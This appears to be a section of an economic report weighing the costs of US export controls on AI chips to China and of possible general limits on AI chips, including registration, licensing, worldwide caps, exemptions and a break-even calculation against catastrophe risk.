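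For each case, the study used the share's earlier movements to predict how it would move with the rest of the market, then compared the prediction with what happened. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value from this extra fall, and multiplying by 156 suppliers gives about $130 billion.

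The $130 billion total is imprecise. Two days after the announcement, the average fall in the suppliers' share prices was 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 3.8%. If the dollar total is uncertain in the same proportion, it could be anywhere from about $75 billion to $190 billion. It is also a one-off loss, not an annual one, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years.

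The study's figure is also not the cost of the AI chip controls, although people sometimes quote it that way. The study covers restrictions on named customers, such as Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC, and its share-price data end in the year the AI chip controls began. For a rough comparison, Nvidia's shares fell 6.9% on the day after it announced the H20 charge, which reduced the company's market value by about $190 billion. Much of the market also fell that day, and Nvidia's shares more than recovered within months. Investors can overreact, or change their minds when other news arrives.

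The suppliers' accounts are more informative about lasting damage. Crosignani and colleagues compared three years of results for suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had listed with those of similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry whose customers it had not listed. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their employment by 6.6%, and their operating profit by about a quarter of its usual level. Banks also gave them smaller term loans and charged them more interest.

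These companies didn't replace the lost customers. The researchers found no increase in customers in the United States or in friendly countries such as Japan and South Korea. So for ordinary suppliers, the critics seem about right to assume that a lost Chinese sale stays lost.

The affected suppliers also gave up business that was still legal, a compliance cost that a budget for lawyers would not include. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and started at least 60% fewer new ones. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared breaking the law if one of these customers passed goods on to a listed company, or expected more restrictions to follow.

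### Who gained the lost business

The listed Chinese companies had about as many suppliers afterward as before. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from their existing suppliers in other countries. Much of the business that American companies lost therefore went to their competitors. Crosignani and colleagues give the Dutch company ASML as an example. Chinese firms bought more of its chip-making machines for several years, until the Dutch government restricted those sales too. Crosignani and colleagues also cite research by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that American controls encouraged innovation in China.

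Critics and defenders draw different lessons from this. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls have accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency and strengthened rival AI ecosystems. In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a defender of controls answers Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study. The defender accepts that controls cost American companies sales and profits, but thinks their position relative to competitors matters more. The defender's main worry is that foreign firms will step in and help China catch up, so the defender would bring allies into the controls rather than drop them.

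For AI chips, the United States is already close to that position. Few companies outside the United States and China make anything comparable to Nvidia's chips, and US rules also cover many foreign chips made with American technology. A Japanese or Dutch supplier is therefore less likely to take the lost sales than in the cases the study examined, and Chinese firms can't yet make enough chips to replace what Nvidia would have sold. That makes the controls more effective, but the sales that do shift to competitors go mainly to Huawei and other Chinese rivals.

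Chip controls can hurt companies and still benefit the country. Crosignani and colleagues mention a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could make Americans better off overall, because selling advanced products also transfers technology. The $130 billion is an important cost, but it isn't enough to determine whether the policy was a mistake.

### A model of losing the whole Chinese market

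ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, estimates what would happen if American companies could sell no chips of any kind to China. ITIF stresses that this is hypothetical and that the actual controls are much narrower. The model starts from sales in 2024:

China's purchases × American share = $151.3 billion × 50.7% = $77 billion.

Losing the whole $77 billion would cut American chip companies' revenue by about 24%. They spend 17.7% of revenue on research, so research spending would fall by about $14 billion a year. If jobs fell in proportion to revenue, the companies would lose just over 80,000. Each of those jobs supports 5.7 others elsewhere in the economy, so almost 500,000 more would be lost.

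ITIF assumes that American companies find no other buyers for the output they can no longer sell, as in the third row of the worked example. It also assumes that foreign rivals take over all the lost sales, in proportion to their existing shares of each kind of chip. In the model, South Korean companies gain $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Chinese ones only $9 billion. World sales don't change, so all the revenue that American companies lose is a transfer to foreign ones.

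The estimate gives little support to the fear that controls would hand the market to China. After five years without American chips, Chinese companies would have 7.5% of the world market instead of 6.3%. Most of the rest would go to countries friendly to the United States. But this result follows from the assumption about existing shares, and a Chinese government that wanted self-sufficiency would instead steer orders to Chinese companies.

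CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* cites Boston Consulting Group's estimate that a complete ban would cut American chip companies' revenue by 37% and eliminate 15,000 to 40,000 skilled jobs. ITIF forecasts a smaller loss of revenue but at least twice as many direct job losses.

ITIF assumes that jobs fall in proportion to revenue. In the New York Fed's figures, employment fell by about three-quarters as much as revenue in percentage terms, so that assumption is only a little pessimistic. The multiplier of 5.7 is more doubtful, because the model doesn't account for people and businesses adjusting. Within a few years, unemployed engineers can often find other work, and restaurants near a closed office can often find other customers.

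ITIF also calculates a milder case, in which American companies lose 10% of their Chinese sales, or $7.7 billion a year. Nvidia alone expected to lose more than that in one quarter of 2025. The AI chip controls cover few products, but one of them was selling in very large quantities.

### Whether research suffers

The critics' most serious claim is that lost sales reduce research and eventually lose the United States its lead. A fixed ratio of research to revenue fits Nvidia badly, though it is a reasonable first guess for a whole industry. Nvidia reported operating expenses, mostly research and development, of $9.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026. This was 57% more than a year earlier, even though sales to China were small in both quarters. Operating expenses were only 8% of revenue, less than half of ITIF's ratio for research alone.

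Nvidia also gave its shareholders $28.1 billion that quarter through share purchases and dividends. If it had earned Huang's $50 billion a year in China and spent 17.7% of it on research, its research spending would have risen by about $2.2 billion a quarter. Shareholders received more than twelve times that amount, so a shortage of cash doesn't limit Nvidia's research.

A company with plenty of cash may still cut research if it expects to earn less from it. China buys about 24% of the world's chips, so a new design is worth less to a company that can't sell it there. This effect is probably weak while Nvidia sells everything it can make, but it would grow if demand elsewhere slowed. Smaller suppliers are more exposed, especially if their banks are also lending less. The New York Fed study found no significant fall in investment by the suppliers it examined, but it measured spending on buildings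 and equipment, so it doesn't show whether they cut research.

### Paperwork and waiting

The official estimate of the compliance burden is tiny. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS expected companies to file 100 more licence applications a year and spend 28.3 more hours on them in total. That is 17 minutes per application, less than the 29.7 minutes the same rule gives for the standard form.

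Both figures can only cover the time it takes to fill in the form. An applicant also has to gather the supporting evidence and arrange the laboratory tests. BIS didn't analyse the effect on small businesses, because the law doesn't require this for export rules. The November 2026 rule will probably cost much more to follow, because it requires ownership checks, and licences for even small orders to five countries.

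Delay may cost more than the paperwork does. Nvidia said its H200 approvals took over half a year. At the rate of progress Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the speed of the fastest data-centre chip available rises about 28% in six months, so a chip that arrives late has already lost some of its value.

### What buyers lose

Chinese buyers pay far more for the chips they can get. On 21 October 2026 a Chinese university agreed to buy two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about $61,000, roughly twice what a $25,000 chip costs after the 25% American tariff. By late October a dealer's quote for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year.

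These price data are weak because a university that buys two cards pays a dealer's mark-up, the server price was a quote rather than a sale, and demand for AI has made memory more expensive everywhere. Still, a premium this large suggests that Chinese users badly want chips they can't get. Supporters of the controls count this as a success when the buyer works for the Chinese military, but it is harder to see what anyone gains when the buyer is a university hospital.

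The largest visible waste is in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s were in storage in early November because Beijing had not let them into mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $3 an hour each, including the power and buildings they need, they would rent for about $1.3 billion a month.

The figure comes from two unnamed people, and it's hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, yet Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of such sales in its latest quarter. Distributors may be holding chips they haven't paid for, Nvidia may have recorded some sales earlier, or the estimate may be too high. If Nvidia still owns many of the chips, it could have to take another write-down.

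### Beijing's response

Washington had approved the export of the chips in Hong Kong, so American controls can't directly explain why the chips are idle. AsiaOne reports that Beijing limits imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Beijing has still let several large internet companies obtain about 10,000 H200s each. Its wish to reduce that dependence may also explain the weak H20 sales of 2025, which VectorShift's summary attributes to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

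No accounting method can divide responsibility for Nvidia's missing revenue between the American and Chinese governments. Critics of the American controls can argue that Beijing would have worried less about depending on Nvidia if the United States had never cut China off. Defenders point out that China was subsidising its own chip industry long before 2022, and both arguments are probably true.

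China has also retaliated more directly. In May 2023, seven months after the first AI chip controls, it banned operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company that doesn't make the GPUs those controls targeted. Micron said at the time that the ban put more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue at risk. According to ITIF, Micron has since decided to stop supplying server chips to China.

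In December 2024, one day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to American buyers. Manufacturers need these metals for radar, fibre-optic cables and some kinds of chips. Shortly before the ban, the US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on both metals would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, a small amount for the American economy. But a factory that can't get a few kilograms of gallium may have to stop making a much more expensive product, and military suppliers have few substitutes.

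Rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and chip-making machines, gave China more leverage. In October 2025, shortly after BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, China announced broad controls on these metals. Within weeks President Trump and President Xi agreed to a truce, under which China suspended its new controls and the United States suspended the ownership rule, both for a year. Retaliation had led the United States to give up part of its own export controls, at least temporarily, in addition to any lost business.

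## What general limits on AI chips would cost the wider economy

The controls in force exclude only some buyers, so Nvidia could probably sell many of the chips it kept from China to someone else. A general limit would apply to American companies too, so Nvidia could not make up for blocked sales by finding other buyers. Governments could register every data-centre chip and check its location, require a licence for holding more than a set amount, or cap the world's AI chips or the size of training runs, as MIRI's draft treaty would.

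### Who pays under each design

| | Registration and location checks | Licence above a set amount | Worldwide cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | a small charge per chip | forms, and chips that wait for approval | no larger models, or much dearer chips |
| Cloud customers | almost nothing | identity checks, fewer small providers | higher prices |
| Scientific centres | paperwork | a licence for each large machine | depends on exemptions |
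| Gamers | nothing | little, unless AI buyers switch to gaming cards | cheaper cards at first, perhaps slower progress |
| Chip makers | paperwork, perhaps some wary foreign buyers | some lost sales | large losses, or higher prices on fewer chips |
| Investors | little | lower value for small AI companies | possibly trillions of dollars on paper |

Registering chips would cost little compared with what companies invest in AI. If location checks, records and inspections cost $100 per chip a year, far more than the servers for the location checks alone, registering 20 million chips would cost $2 billion a year. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures that put companies' worldwide investment in AI at more than $1 trillion in 2026. Registration would add about 0.2% to that.

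Finding undeclared chips would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Under a licensing rule, delays would probably cost more than paperwork. At $3 an hour, 10,000 H100s left idle for a month would lose about $22 million in rent. If all of the roughly ten million chips that companies add in a year waited a month, the loss would be $22 billion. A large cloud company can apply months before its chips arrive, but a start-up that suddenly wins a big contract can't. Many start-ups would rent from the large companies instead, adding to those companies' existing dominance of the market.

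The cost of a general limit depends heavily on its threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also expect enforcement to cost more as the threshold falls, because more people could break the rule. A licence requirement starting at 10,000 chips would affect large companies and a few national laboratories, while one starting at 16 would also affect university departments.

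Who pays for a cap depends on how governments share out the permitted chips. Suppose chip makers sell 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, and each chip costs $7,500 to make. A cap halves sales, and buyers bid the price up to $50,000. The chip makers' revenue falls from $300 billion to $250 billion, but their gross profit falls only from $225 billion to $212.5 billion. Buyers bear nearly all the cost, since they get half as many chips for five-sixths of the money. If governments instead auctioned permits at $20,000 each and chip makers kept charging $30,000, governments would collect $100 billion a year and the chip makers' gross profit would fall to $112.5 billion, half its level before the cap.

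Under a cap on chips, companies that already own them could rent them out for more. But their valuations would fall if the cap also stopped them from training better models, because investors value AI companies largely for products that don't exist yet. A cap on training alone would leave companies free to sell today's models and to buy chips to run them, so it would cost chip makers less than a cap on chips.

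Investors could lose a lot of money quickly, but share prices can fall without production falling. Petrov (2026) calculates in *AI Stock Crash* that Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% of their value, or about $2.7 trillion, between 6 October and 20 November 2026. Nvidia reported record revenue during those weeks.

### How large the boom is

The economist Jason Furman puts American spending on data centres and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Goldman Sachs calculates that investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at more than $430 billion a year worldwide. In the third quarter of 2026, American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, while investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

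Estimates of AI's share of this growth differ widely. The investment firm Apollo, in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, attributes 1.3 percentage points of the American economy's roughly 2% growth over three quarters to AI investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare actual investment with a scenario in which data-centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend.

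Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumes that the United States imports 75% of the extra equipment and construction, and imports don't count towards American GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) also finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from the latest quarter's growth as AI investment added. Furman's figure is the better guide to the effect on the United States.

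It's a poor guide to a worldwide cap, though, because American imports are other countries' production. The extra imports come to about 1% of American GDP, or roughly $340 billion a year. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the processors and memory, so a cap would cost them far more, relative to their size, than it would cost the United States.

Furman also estimated what would happen if the boom ended. Data-centre construction and rising share prices have together raised American GDP by about 0.6%, or $200 billion a year, partly because people who own shares spend more. If both reversed, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. In the model, that is far short of a recession, but Furman warns that this is only one model. A sudden cap might do more damage if companies that had borrowed to build data centres couldn't repay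 their loans.

### Why spending is a poor measure of the loss

If a cap stopped $1 trillion of AI investment, the money, workers and materials could go to other uses. The economy would then lose only the difference in returns. If AI investment would have earned 10% a year and the next best use earns 6%, the loss would be $40 billion a year.

There is good evidence that AI is taking resources from other projects. By Furman's figures, private investment outside data centres and their equipment has fallen from 16.8% of American GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs, spending on building factories fell by 22%, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13% each. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) describes widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers. Housing investment has fallen in six of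 the last seven quarters, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) says that data centres have squeezed out home building.

Builders have dropped projects partly because interest rates are high. Baker says most economists blame AI spending for the bulk of the past year's one-point rise in long-term rates, but he isn't sure they are right. Deportations have also reduced the number of construction workers. A cap would release workers and money for housing, but it wouldn't bring back every dropped project.

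The same caution applies to jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, about 0.2% of all American jobs. Its June estimate was 212,000. Lichtenberg points out that this is an estimate rather than a headcount, and that the work ends when the building is finished. Many of these people could build houses instead, though the move might be slow in the present labour market. American employers cut 6,000 jobs overall in November, and one economist called data-centre work "the one area which continues to be a bright spot".

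Spending figures can also understate the loss, because they leave out AI's later effects on productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that AI has had only small effects on American productivity so far. They think large and lasting effects are likely but are unsure how large and how soon. A cap imposed now could give up most of the benefit while saving only some of the cost.

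Forecasts of that benefit vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do by the savings on each, and estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. His estimate is deliberately conservative. If AI instead raised annual growth by one percentage point, output after a decade would be about 10% higher than without AI.

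Some of the benefit never appears in GDP at all. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots for a month. Someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it, so the answer measures the benefit beyond the price, which economists call consumer surplus. The average answer in March 2026 was $124.50. With 115 million adult users, that comes to

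$124.50 × 12 × 115 million = $172 billion a year,

compared with $116 billion in 2025. The median answer was only $11.40 a month, so a minority of users who value AI very highly account for most of the total.

A cap on new chips or larger models would prevent some of the future increase in this $172 billion, and it could raise prices if more people wanted to use the same chips. It wouldn't take away the current amount, since people could keep using existing models.

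### What gamers and scientists would gain or lose

People who buy chips for other work are already paying for the AI boom. Graphics cards became 35% more expensive in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in ten countries. Nvidia's entry-level RTX 5050 now costs 41% more than its recommended price on average, and 68% more in the United States. Petrov gives prices for some other parts:

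| Item | Earlier price | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 gigabytes of DDR5 memory, Germany | €75 (July 2025) | €468 |
| RTX 5070, United States | $549 (recommended) | about $900 |
| RTX 5080, United States | $999 (recommended) | about $2,200 |

Memory is the main link between the market for AI chips and the market for graphics cards and ordinary computers. The same few companies make memory for all of them, and AI companies can pay the most. Sales of graphics boards usually rise by 13.6% in the third quarter, but this year they fell by 9.9% (Peddie 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*). That is about 2.9 million fewer boards than the usual pattern would have produced, though some gamers had bought early to avoid price rises. Carollo and colleagues find that higher prices for memory chips, software and some other goods have together been large enough to raise overall inflation.

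A cap would probably make this hardware cheaper. If it took $200 off the price of each graphics card, buyers of 45 million cards a year would save $9 billion. Most of that would be a transfer from the companies that make memory and cards, but people who now go without a card would also gain. Prices would fall with a delay, because shops first sell the stock they bought at higher prices. The fall in AI share prices this autumn hadn't lowered hardware prices by late November, presumably because AI companies hadn't cancelled their orders.

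In the longer run, a cap on AI chips might hurt gamers. Nvidia's operating expenses, which are mostly for research, now exceed the revenue of the division that includes gaming. Gaming cards share much of their design with AI chips, so AI customers are paying for research that gamers also benefit from. Nvidia designed new gaming cards for many years on a much smaller budget, so a cap would more likely slow their progress than end it. Memory companies might also build fewer factories, and memory prices could then rise again.

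Scientists are more exposed to these limits, because the chips they need are often versions of AI products. AMD is unlikely to keep designing a chip with strong 64-bit arithmetic for a few laboratories if it can't spread the cost of the whole chip family over AI customers. A cap that counted every fast chip would also restrict supercomputers that do no AI work.

If a cap exempted gaming cards, gamers could face higher prices from the start, because AI companies that couldn't get data-centre chips might buy gaming cards to run models, as cryptocurrency miners once did for mining. Matching the 16-bit speed of a million H100s would take about 4.7 million RTX 5090s, which is a tenth of the graphics boards sold in a year.

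### What each exemption would let through

| Exemption | Whom it protects | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | gamers, designers, small laboratories | running open-weight models on a growing scale |
| Scientific centres | climate and materials research | any AI training the centres choose to do |
| Small sites | universities, start-ups | one training run spread over many sites |
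| Groups of chips with slow outside links | companies that serve finished models | many agents, and some training |
| Chips already sold | their present owners | about 20 million H100-equivalents |

The exemption for science is easy to defend, but it could cover a very large amount of computing. Switzerland's Alps, the supercomputer on which universities trained Apertus, has more than 10,000 H100-class GPUs. At 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. A government could demand records of each job, but the exemption would then need nearly as much supervision as a licence.

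Regulators could protect most of today's users by slowing the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and outside connections only good enough for sending text. Such a group can answer questions but can't usefully join thousands of others in a training run. It can still train a model by itself, though. In a year, 128 H100s at 40% of peak speed do 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the limit that MIRI's treaty would set for any training run. These groups could also do much of the work of reinforcement learning, because a lot of that work is running the model.

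An exemption for small sites has a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government that wanted to cheat would spread its training across many such sites. Each exemption therefore reduces both the cost of a cap and the protection it gives, and any calculation of the savings has to include the lost protection.

### A break-even calculation

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a cap that cost 1% of it would cost $1.2 trillion a year. The 1% is a high estimate on the 2026 figures. Even if a cap ended the American boom completely, the loss would be Furman's $200 billion, which is less than 0.2% of world output, though he leaves out future productivity and most of the production in Asia.

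A cap pays for itself if it prevents at least as much expected loss as it causes:

fall in the yearly chance of catastrophe = yearly cost of the cap / loss from the catastrophe.

If the cap costs 1% of a year's output and the catastrophe would destroy one full year's output, the cap has to lower the annual chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point to break even. The table gives the reduction needed for other costs and sizes of catastrophe.

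| Loss from the catastrophe | Cap costs 0.1% a year | Cap costs 1% a year | Cap costs 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a year's output (a severe world recession) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| One year's output | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Ten years' output | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Fifty years' output (human extinction) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

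The estimate that extinction would cost fifty years' output counts only lost production. If output grows by 2% a year and people discount future output at 4% a year, all future output is worth 1 / (0.04 − 0.02) = 50 times this year's. At a discount rate of 7%, it is worth only 20 times this year's, and a cap that costs 1% of a year's output would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 2,000 to break even. Valuing lives for their own sake would raise the estimated cost of extinction. If each life counts for 100 times the average person's yearly output, extinction costs 100 years' output, and the cap needs to lower the chance by only 1 in 10,000.

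The cost may not stay at 1%, because a cap gives up more each year if AI would have kept improving productivity. For a cap that lasts ten years, with extinction counted as fifty years' output, the total fall in the chance over the decade would have to be:

- 1 in 1,400 if the cap gives up the whole of Acemoglu's 0.66%, which builds up evenly over the decade;
- 1 in 500 if it costs a steady 1% a year;
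- 1 in 90 if it gives up one percentage point of growth every year.

These figures assume that the economy catches up as soon as the cap ends. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction in the decade would accept the most expensive of these caps if it removed about a ninth of the danger. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would accept the cheapest cap only if it removed nearly three-quarters of the danger, and would reject the other two even if they removed all of it.

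### Whether the inputs are good enough to use

Sceptics of such calculations can point out that there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Well-informed people's estimates of this risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and forecasts of AI's economic benefits vary almost as much. Calculations with such uncertain inputs can support almost any policy, and a precise result like 1 in 5,000 can hide that.

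The formula also depends on how much a cap would change the chance of catastrophe, which is even harder to estimate than the chance itself. A cap might raise the chance by pushing development into secret projects that take less care. It could also lead to a war over enforcement, or delay AI tools that would help to stop a pandemic. If it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 5,000 but raised the chance of an equally bad war by the same amount, the world would lose 1% of its output with no overall reduction in risk.

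People who think the risk dominates reply that refusing to calculate doesn't avoid the choice, because leaving AI chips unrestricted is a bet on the same uncertain inputs. They add that extinction would leave no chance to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, so their argument doesn't rely on small probabilities. If they are right, a cap that worked would be worth far more than 1% of world output.

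Others reach a similar conclusion even when the chance of catastrophe is small, by counting all the people who might live in the distant future. This is the weaker argument, because it can justify almost any sacrifice. If extinction counts as the loss of a million years' output, it would be worth giving up half of everything the world produces in a year to cut that year's chance of extinction by 1 in 2 million. Few people would accept that. A cap that costs 1% a year can be justified without this argument, provided that a catastrophe is reasonably likely and the cap really makes it less likely.

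The uncertainty matters much less for registration. At $2 billion a year, it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 3 million, or prevented a much smaller disaster slightly more often. Even a sceptic might accept it as a way to keep a stricter limit possible, if governments didn't misuse the register. Supporters of a cap would answer that registration alone doesn't stop anyone building a dangerous model. The world's stock of AI chips has also been more than doubling every year, so a government that waits two years for better evidence may have to bring more than four times as many chips under its cap.
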